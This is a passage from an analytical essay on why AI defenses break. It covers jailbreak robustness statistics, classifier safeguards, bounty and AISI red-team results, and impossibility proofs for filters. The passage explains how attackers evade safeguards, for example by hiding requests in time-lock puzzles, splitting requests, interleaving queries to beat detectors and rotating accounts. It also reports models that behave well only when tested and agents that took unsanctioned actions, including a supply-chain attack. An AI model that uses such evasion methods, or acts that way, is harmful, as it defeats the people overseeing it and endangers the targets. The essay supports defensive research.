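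min over *D* of [ max over *A* of *H*(*D*, *A*) ] ≥ max over *A* of [ min over *D* of *H*(*D*, *A*) ]

The left side is the harm when the attacker moves last, and the right side is the harm when the defender does. The two sides can be equal, for example when a third defense stops both attacks, and then the order of moves doesn't matter. The defender can also toss a coin to choose a defense for each input after the attacker has committed to that input, which cuts the attacker's success rate in the toy game from 100% to 50%.

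A robustness certificate works like the third defense, within its limits. Goodfellow and Papernot give another example, differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that the model reveals very little about any one person's data. Its guarantee assumes nothing about what the attacker knows or can do, so attackers gain no advantage from seeing the defense before choosing an attack. However, differential privacy protects training data and doesn't stop adversarial examples.

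Attackers also get the last move partly because of how research works. A published defense stays fixed while attackers study it, but a company can change a deployed defense after every attack. For example, a popular jailbreak template failed on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in JailbreakBench's tests, probably because OpenAI had already patched the models in response to it.

A patch doesn't stop the attacker from running a new search. PGD and GCG are search procedures that researchers can rerun to produce a new attack on each new target, while most defenses are fixed before the search begins. Adversarial training is also a procedure, which designers rerun for each new network with newly computed attacks, and this is probably part of why it has lasted.

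### What 3,000 tries can do

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.001 and *k* at 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A developer who tried the same thing 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but an attacker with a script can easily make 3,000 tries.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If they aren't, the real chance of success can be lower or higher. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 3,000 identical tries are no more likely to succeed than one. If the provider closes an account after 50 suspicious requests, the chance of success falls to about 5%, although an attacker with 60 accounts can still make 3,000 tries. A search that learns from its failures, as PAIR does, can succeed more often than the formula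 predicts because its later tries have better odds than its first.

A subtler mistake is to use an average for *p*. Suppose the average success rate is 0.001 because one request in a hundred works 10% of the time and the other 99 never work. After 3,000 tries at each, the attacker has still succeeded on only 1% of the requests.

Real data lie in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which Hughes and colleagues attacked leading models with many random variations of 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. On most models, the average failure rate across all requests fell much more slowly, because a minority of requests had very low odds of success and soon accounted for nearly all the remaining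 failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception and had no such group, since every request eventually worked on it.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They let *p* vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with two parameters *a* and *b*. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that have not yet worked is roughly:

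*C* × *N*⁻ᵃ

*C* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*. In the tests, *a* was often below 1, so the decline was slow. When *a* is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries cut the remaining share by 60%.

If the average *p* is still 0.001 but the odds vary between requests with *a* at 0.4, 3,000 tries succeed on about 58% of requests instead of the 95% calculated originally. Reaching 95% takes around 710,000 tries. As long as the tries at each request are independent, unequal odds always lower the expected share of successes for a given average, so the simple formula gives the attacker's best case.

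Feng and colleagues made 100 tries per request and used them to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack can overtake another as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text started behind the more sophisticated ADV-LLM attack but was ahead by the fifteenth try. Such forecasts have limits, because the slow decline can't continue forever on a finite list of requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that once the single hardest request dominates what is left, the remaining share falls exponentially again.

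An attacker's chance of success also depends on their aim. Someone who needs one particular answer may have to make a request that hardly ever works, while someone who would accept any of a hundred answers can focus on the requests most likely to succeed.

Repeated attempts also give an unreliable judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests, the success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 50% under a stricter judge, and about 42% by their own informal reading. So more than half of the apparent successes were probably false. But 42% is high for an attacker who only repeated the request, so the search premise still holds in a weaker form.

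### Who gains from breaking a defense

In 2020 Carlini argued that someone who has spent six months building a defense has no incentive to try hard to break it, because a successful attack would leave them with a negative result that nobody will publish. He didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Good attacks take time, and people tend not to spend it on work that nobody requires and that can only hurt their paper.

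Reviewers can't make up for this, because few of them know how to check a robustness evaluation. With dozens of defense papers at each major conference, some will go only to reviewers who lack that expertise, and a few of those will be accepted by luck.

Carlini also criticized what reviewers rewarded. As far as he could tell, they accepted a defense paper only if it claimed the defense worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and they rejected good papers with narrower claims. If he is right, conferences favored the claims most likely to be false, and some of the broken defenses reflect reviewers' preferences more than the limits of what designers can do.

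Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain of the opposite problem in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that so many broken defenses have made reviewers suspicious, and that reviewers now reject new ones for insufficient testing even without evidence of a flaw. Both complaints can be true, because reviewers who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will accept some bad papers and reject some good ones.

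Zimmermann and colleagues offer a partial remedy that tests the evaluation instead of the defense. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with a new two-way classifier, trained so that each test image has at least one allowed change that flips the answer. Then they run the defense designers' own attack to see whether it finds those changes. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two were also weaker than claimed. A reviewer could ask for this test without having to break the defense, though passing it wouldn't prove the defense sound.

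Incentives explain why false claims get published, but not why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still only about 75% after years of work by people who tested their models thoroughly and reported what they found. Better reviewing would keep more broken defenses out of the literature, but it wouldn't by itself produce strong ones.

### Attacks and defenses face different tests of survival

Much of the contrast between lasting attacks and failed defenses arises because we judge them by different tests. A defense lasts only if nobody defeats it, whereas an attack lasts if researchers keep finding it useful.

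Almost no attack would last if attacks were judged as defenses are, by whether later work beats them. PGD surpassed FGSM, Auto-PGD surpassed PGD, and newer jailbreaks now do far better than GCG on most closed models. Researchers still call the older attacks standards because they serve as a minimum test, which doesn't have to be the strongest one. By the same lenient rule, adversarial training is a reference defense. The idea is older than PGD, but the version that lasted comes from the same 2017 paper, and designers of new image defenses still build on it or compare their work with it.

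Most attacks disappear too. Cinà and colleagues note that inventors of new attacks keep showing that theirs beat earlier ones, but in experiments they chose themselves. In the team's own comparison, only a very few attacks stood out. Zhang's literature survey, described below, covers 644 attack papers. Even if 20 of those attacks had become reference methods, that would be only about 3%.

Attacks fail too, but their failures are harder to see. When a defense fails, a published paper names it and reports its new accuracy, but nobody writes a paper when people stop running an attack that never caught on. The published record therefore makes defenses look worse relative to attacks than they are.

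Even so, an outdated attack did fool its original target, whereas a broken defense never protected its model as well as claimed. Anyone who relied on that defense had less protection than they thought.

### Counting attack and defense papers

Zhang tested whether the field simply produces more attacks. He took 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, most of them from leading security conferences, and sorted the works they cite. After removing duplicates he had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defense. The balance depends heavily on where the papers appeared:

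| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

Security venues favor attacks, while the four general AI conferences in the table favor defenses. The total for AI venues is nearly even, but computer vision strongly favors attacks, with attack-to-defense ratios of 10 and 17 at its other two main conferences.

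The overall ratio is fragile because it depends on which surveys Zhang included. One survey, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Across all 16 surveys, counting a paper once for each survey that cites it, the ratio of attacks to defenses is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the certified robustness survey. Zhang acknowledges that these citations show how survey authors present the field and don't directly measure what it produces. The papers Zhang counted also cover much more than adversarial examples and jailbreaks, including attacks that extract private training data or copy a model.

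Still, 518 is a lot of defense papers. A shortage of attempts can't explain why so few defenses have lasted.

Zhang wants stronger incentives for defense research, but he also gives two replies. One is that a field has to map its threats before it can defend against them. That argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, and in Zhang's data the gap widened as the field grew. The other is that the bottleneck is deploying defenses, which may require new hardware, slow the system down or reduce accuracy. Companies also have little reason to publish the protections they use, so some working defenses may be missing from any count of papers.

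### Attacks under generous conditions

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers also judge attack papers more leniently, letting them assume access and knowledge that real attackers would rarely have while expecting defenses to be nearly perfect against those same attackers.

They illustrate this with a 2023 USENIX Security paper about software that looks for hospital staff snooping in patient records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who makes extra record requests to disguise an illicit one. In the paper's harder setting, the attacker knows only part of the hospital's access log, but that part still contains about 24,700 requests a week. A typical physician sees about 20 patients a day, so even one working all seven days would see about 140. The paper also assumes the attacker fully knows the detection model, which IT staff would normally control.

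Real attackers may not need such methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for attempts to evade a deployed phishing-page detector. They found a few, none of which used a published attack algorithm. Instead, the phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

A deployed system can also watch for attacks in progress. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack, a black-box random search, against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It fooled the model in all 100 trials, using about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that raises an alarm when a query closely resembles one of the previous 50, and Square Attack succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials before triggering the alarm. Inserting 35 harmless queries between the suspicious ones raised that to 23. With even more harmless queries in between, attackers succeeded almost every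 time, but they had to send far more queries overall and correctly guess how many past queries the detector stored.

This is a fair criticism of how people read attack papers, but the broken defenses still failed to do what most of their designers had claimed, which was to make the model itself withstand a white-box attacker. The detector also can't help once an attacker has a copy of the model and can search for attacks in private, as anyone can with open weights. The detector supports a different claim, that a particular system makes attacks slow enough to notice, and researchers have tested that claim much less.

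### Why cryptography has defenses that last

Goodfellow and Papernot observed that in cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage. AES, the US encryption standard since 2001, is still the benchmark that other designs have to match. Cryptographers also publish their designs and assume that the attacker moves last, so moving last can't be enough by itself to defeat a defense.

Cryptographers' proposed defenses often fail. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks the 69 designs that entered a 2017 NIST competition for encryption and signatures that can withstand quantum computers. By late 2023, researchers had broken 33 of them, or 48%. Of the 48 designs that were unbroken after the first round, 12 were broken later. NIST chose 28 designs for the second round, and researchers broke 10 of those.

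One of them, SIKE, survived until 2022. NIST selected it for a fourth round, and a few weeks later researchers broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

The designs NIST chose did worse than those it passed over, of which only two in 20 were later broken. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have valued speed over security, or that its choices attracted more attackers. If the extra attackers explain the difference, the unbroken designs, like unbroken image defenses, may just be ones that few people have tried to break.

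Cryptography therefore has lasting standards because some designs survive the same kind of scrutiny, not because few new designs fail. Machine learning lacks several of the conditions that make that survival possible.

Each design in the competition had to name the security property it aimed for, and NIST required that any attack take at least as much computation as finding an AES key by trying them all. This made it clear what would count as a break. It is harder to define a successful jailbreak because people still disagree about which answers are harmful.

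Encryption relies on a key that the intended reader has and the attacker doesn't. A chatbot has no such secret to separate legitimate users from attackers, because it has to give useful answers to strangers, and attackers send text through the same channel as everyone else.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search but adds very little work for the user. AES with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tested a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, so 3,000 tries give an attacker almost no chance of finding the key. The repeated-trials argument works against machine learning because *p* is much larger there, and nobody has found a comparable way to shrink it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy from adversarial training levels off near 90%, even with more computing power.

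Cryptographic designs have a wide safety margin. Bernstein counts a design as broken if a known attack needs less computation than the AES search, even if nobody could run the attack in practice. For 13 of the 33 broken designs, he relies on an estimate of the computation needed, which in one case was 2¹²¹ operations. Cryptographers can therefore often abandon a weakened design before anyone exploits it. An image model with 75% robust accuracy has no such margin, because known attacks already fool it on a quarter of the test images.

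### Two impossibility proofs and their assumptions

Two formal results seem to settle the matter in the attacker's favor for language models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

*P* = *w* × *P*₋ + (1 − *w*) × *P*₊

Before any prompt, the ill-behaved part *P*₋ has weight *w*, which safety training has made very small. The attacker's prompt consists of sentences that *P*₋ would be likely to produce. By the ordinary rules of probability, each such sentence shifts weight toward *P*₋, because it is better evidence for that part than for the other. With enough sentences, the whole model behaves almost exactly like *P*₋. The number of sentences that suffices is:

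(log(1/*w*) + log(1/*t*) + log 4) / *D*

Here *D* measures how strongly a typical sentence favors *P*₋ over *P*₊, and *t* is how close the attacker wants to get to *P*₋'s behavior, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggest values of *D* between 5 and 20. With *D* at 10, *t* at 0.1 and *w* at one in a billion, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If the ill-behaved part were a billion times rarer, five sentences would be enough.

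The argument's weak point is its assumption about *P*₋. Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as covering any behavior that a model has some chance of showing, but the theorem applies only if a part of the model has nonzero weight and stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. A model that writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, has some chance of bad behavior but contains no such part, and no prompt could raise the 1%. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given model is of this kind.

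Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that real models behave as their theory predicts. Llama 2 13B chat began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly the number their fitted values predicted. But they couldn't extract the model's actual ill-behaved part, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They also tested traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous instructions. The theorem assumes that the attacker's prompt can be as long as necessary, and they acknowledge that a length limit could in theory protect a model.

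Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts before a model reads them. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that someone can create quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. The construction has three steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. An ordinary text generator makes many random choices as it writes. The attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle, which looks just as random, and gets a prompt that resembles any innocent one.
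3. The model recovers the puzzle from the text, solves it and obeys the request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, because it would have to solve the puzzle first. In this case the attacker has the secret to protect, so strong cryptography hurts the defender.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model and no access to its internals. It also assumes a model built to look for such puzzles and follow the instructions hidden in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

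That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but they proved only that no fast external prompt filter can protect every possible model. This leaves open whether one could protect the models that companies sell. They have a similar theorem for filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. For that theorem, they choose both the model and the standard of harm to suit the proof. The prompt-filter proof doesn't cover a filter that is about as slow as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activity. The first roughly doubles the computation needed for every answer. JBShield is an example of the second, and an adaptive attack broke it.

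## What the record implies for safety training and deployed safeguards

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests largely by training them on examples of such requests with suitable replies. Many of the broken defenses were also trained on examples, and they worked well against familiar attacks but badly against new ones. This suggests that a chatbot's good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence that it will behave well under attack.

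### From broken defenses to safety training

Learning from examples isn't a fatal weakness in itself, since adversarial training also does it, using newly generated attacks. Safety training falls somewhere between adversarial training and training on a fixed set of examples. Rando and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune a model against a new attack after someone reports it, which is much slower than finding new attacks at every training step.

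In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how much safety training helps against people trying to get around it. They took a sample of prompts that people had written while attacking the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding two classifiers, separate models that screen the prompt and the answer, cut this to 0.5%. On a different set of jailbreaks, generated by machine, the safety-trained model failed 86% of the time without classifiers.

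These are difficult tests of safety training. The people who wrote prompts were attacking a safety-trained model, so they had reason to avoid requests it would plainly refuse. The machine-made set left out prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. Both figures show that safety training stopped few of the attempts designed to get around it, as we would expect from the record of broken defenses, but they don't measure how often it stops someone who simply asks.

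The classifiers also learned from examples, though, and they did far better on the same prompts. They had a narrower task, recognizing dangerous content about a few kinds of weapon, and their training examples included many rewordings, translations and known styles of jailbreak. They generally became more robust as Sharma and colleagues used larger models, more data and more varied rewordings. The inference therefore applies better to general refusal training, at least as it was in 2024, than to everything that learns from examples.

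Refusal training has probably improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 model, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques. Attackers can still concentrate on the remaining 8.5%.

Ordinary tests average over typical requests, so they put no limit on a model's worst case, however the developer trained it. Recent models may also recognize when they are being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

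### What an adversary can't cause

Carlini gave a similar warning to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* presented his own field as a cautionary tale. Its researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years but made very limited progress on telling a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. He said alignment researchers had a harder problem and maybe less time, and advised them to avoid any problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. Guaranteeing that no input will ever make a model give harmful advice would require solving them, but limiting what a model can do, whatever it writes, might not.

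Carlini also argued that attacks matter even to people who aren't worried about attackers. If an adversary tries to make something happen and can't, he said, it won't happen by chance either, because otherwise the adversary would have succeeded.

Testing can rule out bad behavior in use if two conditions hold. Testers must be able to create every situation the model will meet in use, and they must search thoroughly enough to find any situation that triggers the behavior.

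Testers can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in a million, and their methods are no better than chance at finding it. In 200,000 attempts, they would have an 18% chance of seeing it, but 100 million ordinary conversations would contain about 100 cases.

A model that pursues a bad outcome can also violate the condition that *U* lies inside *T*. For example, a model might behave well until it sees convincing evidence that it is no longer being tested, such as a message with a digital signature that the testers can't forge. The testers can't create that situation, but it may well arise in use. The harm wouldn't be random, because the model would be looking for an opportunity, and it might search better than the testers did. Carlini's claim therefore holds for accidents, given a good enough search, but it doesn't cover this kind of model.

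Known incidents are less clear-cut. During a routine cyber test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October 2026, it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. An adversary could presumably have produced the same behavior on purpose, which fits Carlini's claim. But a standard jailbreak test wouldn't have revealed it, because such tests only check whether a user can obtain forbidden answers.

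### Why language models may be the harder case

Rando and colleagues caution that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress, because problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem was. One reason they give is that "harmful" has no formal definition.

Automated attacks on image classifiers work better than manual ones, so a designer can run strong attacks during training. As of 2025, the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, and a designer can't easily run those inside a training loop. Attackers with access to a language model's weights may also retrain it, which would have been a trivial way to defeat an image classifier.

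Language-model defenses are harder to evaluate than image defenses, partly because companies update their models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language-model defense. He acknowledged that text might be easier to defend because it offers far fewer possible inputs than an image.

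Companies and their attackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said this wasn't a real jailbreak.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument, including that blocking a behavior may be easier than classifying everything. An image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives in any context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a request into innocent-looking questions. Later evidence partly supports the objection, since narrow classifiers have done much better than general refusal training.

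Another objection is that several imperfect layers may make failures rare enough, even if no layer is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test defenses that are complicated and secret. Anthropic reduced this problem in its 2025 test by describing the system's architecture to the attackers, although it left some details out of the published paper.

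Some researchers argue that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Their view was a fair summary in early 2025, and later tests of deployed safeguards bear most directly on it.

### What Constitutional Classifiers stop and what they cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developer can therefore cover a new danger by editing the list. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

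Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent only universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful requests in a subject area. They reasoned that a novice attempting a long technical process needs reliable help at nearly every step. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. This calculation favors the defender, because an attacker who gets stuck on one step can try a different jailbreak.

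To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the 113 reports got more than six answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, but none got all ten. Many of the best reports exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that scored points by volume.

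The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that a single system was both practical and resistant to determined human attackers.

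Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, come much closer. They report human attacks on an older system and three replacements. Attackers had beaten the older system partly because its output classifier didn't have access to the prompt, so the replacements evaluate the prompt and output together. A serious break here means a method that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the usual detail.

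| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version takes little compute because its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra computation instead of causing a refusal, so developers can make it very sensitive. The probe also uses the model's internal activity, so the impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues for fast external filters doesn't apply to it.

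Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one serious break, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Four of the 13 breaks in the older system were universal and took an average of 27 hours each to find.

The production version's record is encouraging, but it rests on a small number of breaks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three replacements together provide better evidence, because they had 8 breaks when the old rate would have produced about 19. That comparison is rough, since attempts build on one another and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Experts outside the bounty program also used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

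The reduction in computation is clearer than the reduction in refusals. The production version adds less than 1% to computation, if the older system added about as much as the one from 2025. For refusals, Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older system in their table had already reached 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests.

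A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older system. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, since the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

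### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's experts attack leading companies' safeguards with the companies' agreement, and by late 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks for every system tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. For one model, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, using a publicly known weakness. For the other, it took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to develop a new method.

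Progress on safeguards has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking biological safeguards took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in AISI's data. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

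Seven hours is an impressive fortyfold increase, but it is still only one working day. AISI points out that a novice would probably need far longer. However, only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend that time. If they share it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

Automation can also lower the cost of an attack. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. By AISI's account, people had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking that defense and found only one complete break. The automated attack also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 at a cost of about $210.

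Those prices leave out months of development. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of the 660,000 queries raised a flag and the provider closed any account after 100 flags, an attacker without that exemption would need 3,300 accounts. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack, so it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

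### Safeguards on the models of 2026

Claude Fable 5 is unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic released it with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That disrupts users much more than refusing 0.05% of queries would, even allowing for the difference between sessions and queries and for users still getting an answer. This is because legitimate security work often looks like an attack, and because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The disruption can be reduced, however. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%.

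A public bounty program for Fable 5 attracted about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that these produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. AISI had less time but made progress toward a universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an outside test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than the overall averages suggested.

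OpenAI's safeguards have had mixed results too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports safer responses to harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from more refusals.

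### Three goals for a safeguard

A developer might want to ensure that no jailbreak exists, that jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find, or that someone catches and fixes them before they do much harm. The record is strong evidence against achieving the first goal. Researchers couldn't prevent every attack even when attackers could make only small changes to small images, and AISI has broken every system in its published tests. Anthropic itself says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

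Defenses have had more success with the second goal. Attacks on the best-defended topics now take experts hours or days instead of minutes, and the defenses need little extra computing. The added effort will stop most curious users, but a well-funded group can pay for a few weeks of expert work.

We can learn very little about the third goal from broken academic defenses, because researchers attacked fixed versions that nobody was monitoring or repairing. Fable 5 is the best public example of a repair. Three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more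 harmless coding requests.

The model was unavailable for nearly three weeks, although the government's review may have taken longer than the repair. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. To make such judgments more consistent, Anthropic and several other companies have drafted a severity scale. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect that flaw.

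Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help detect attacks, and is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. This approach works best against harms that take many interactions, such as a long hacking campaign, because the developer has time to notice. It works badly when one answer is enough, since a patch can't take back information the attacker already has. It doesn't work at all for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that other people run.

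In the Fable 5 case, researchers found the bypass, and their report reached the government within days. Criminals have no reason to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Developers have to find such attacks in their own traffic, and they have published little about how often they succeed in doing so.

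## How a safety claim could be certified

Calling an AI system "certified" can mean three things. It can mean that there is a mathematical proof, such as the guarantee that comes with randomized smoothing. It can mean that there is a test report, which records that certain attackers failed to break the system with a certain amount of time and money. Or it can mean that an outside body, such as a regulator, has approved the system.

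A proof covers every attack within its limits, including ones nobody has invented yet, while a test report covers only the attackers who took part. Approval means that someone other than the developer considered the evidence good enough under some set of rules, so it is only as strong as the proof or tests behind it. Similarly, Tekeste and colleagues say that regulations and standards provide no direct technical assurance but can require organizations to check and enforce robustness.

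### What a proof can cover in text

Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language among the field's main research gaps. Most existing certificates for text apply to classifiers and cover small edits of a fixed kind, such as replacing words with listed synonyms or adding a limited number of tokens.

Suppose a filter flags a certain harmful request, and an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of it. The defender runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the defender blocks the message. One of these versions is the original request, so the defender always blocks the attack. This guarantee holds against GCG and any better token search.

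The guarantee does little against jailbreaks in general. An attacker who rewords the request, or splits it into innocent-looking questions, has written a different message, and the proof doesn't apply to it. Nor does it help with requests that the filter misses in the first place. Checking 21 versions also blocks more harmless messages. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the defender would block 19% of them. (Checks on nearly identical texts aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower.)

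A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for harmful answers. Proofs therefore work better for narrow rules that a program can enforce, such as that an assistant never sends email to an address its user hasn't approved.

### What 300 clean trials establish

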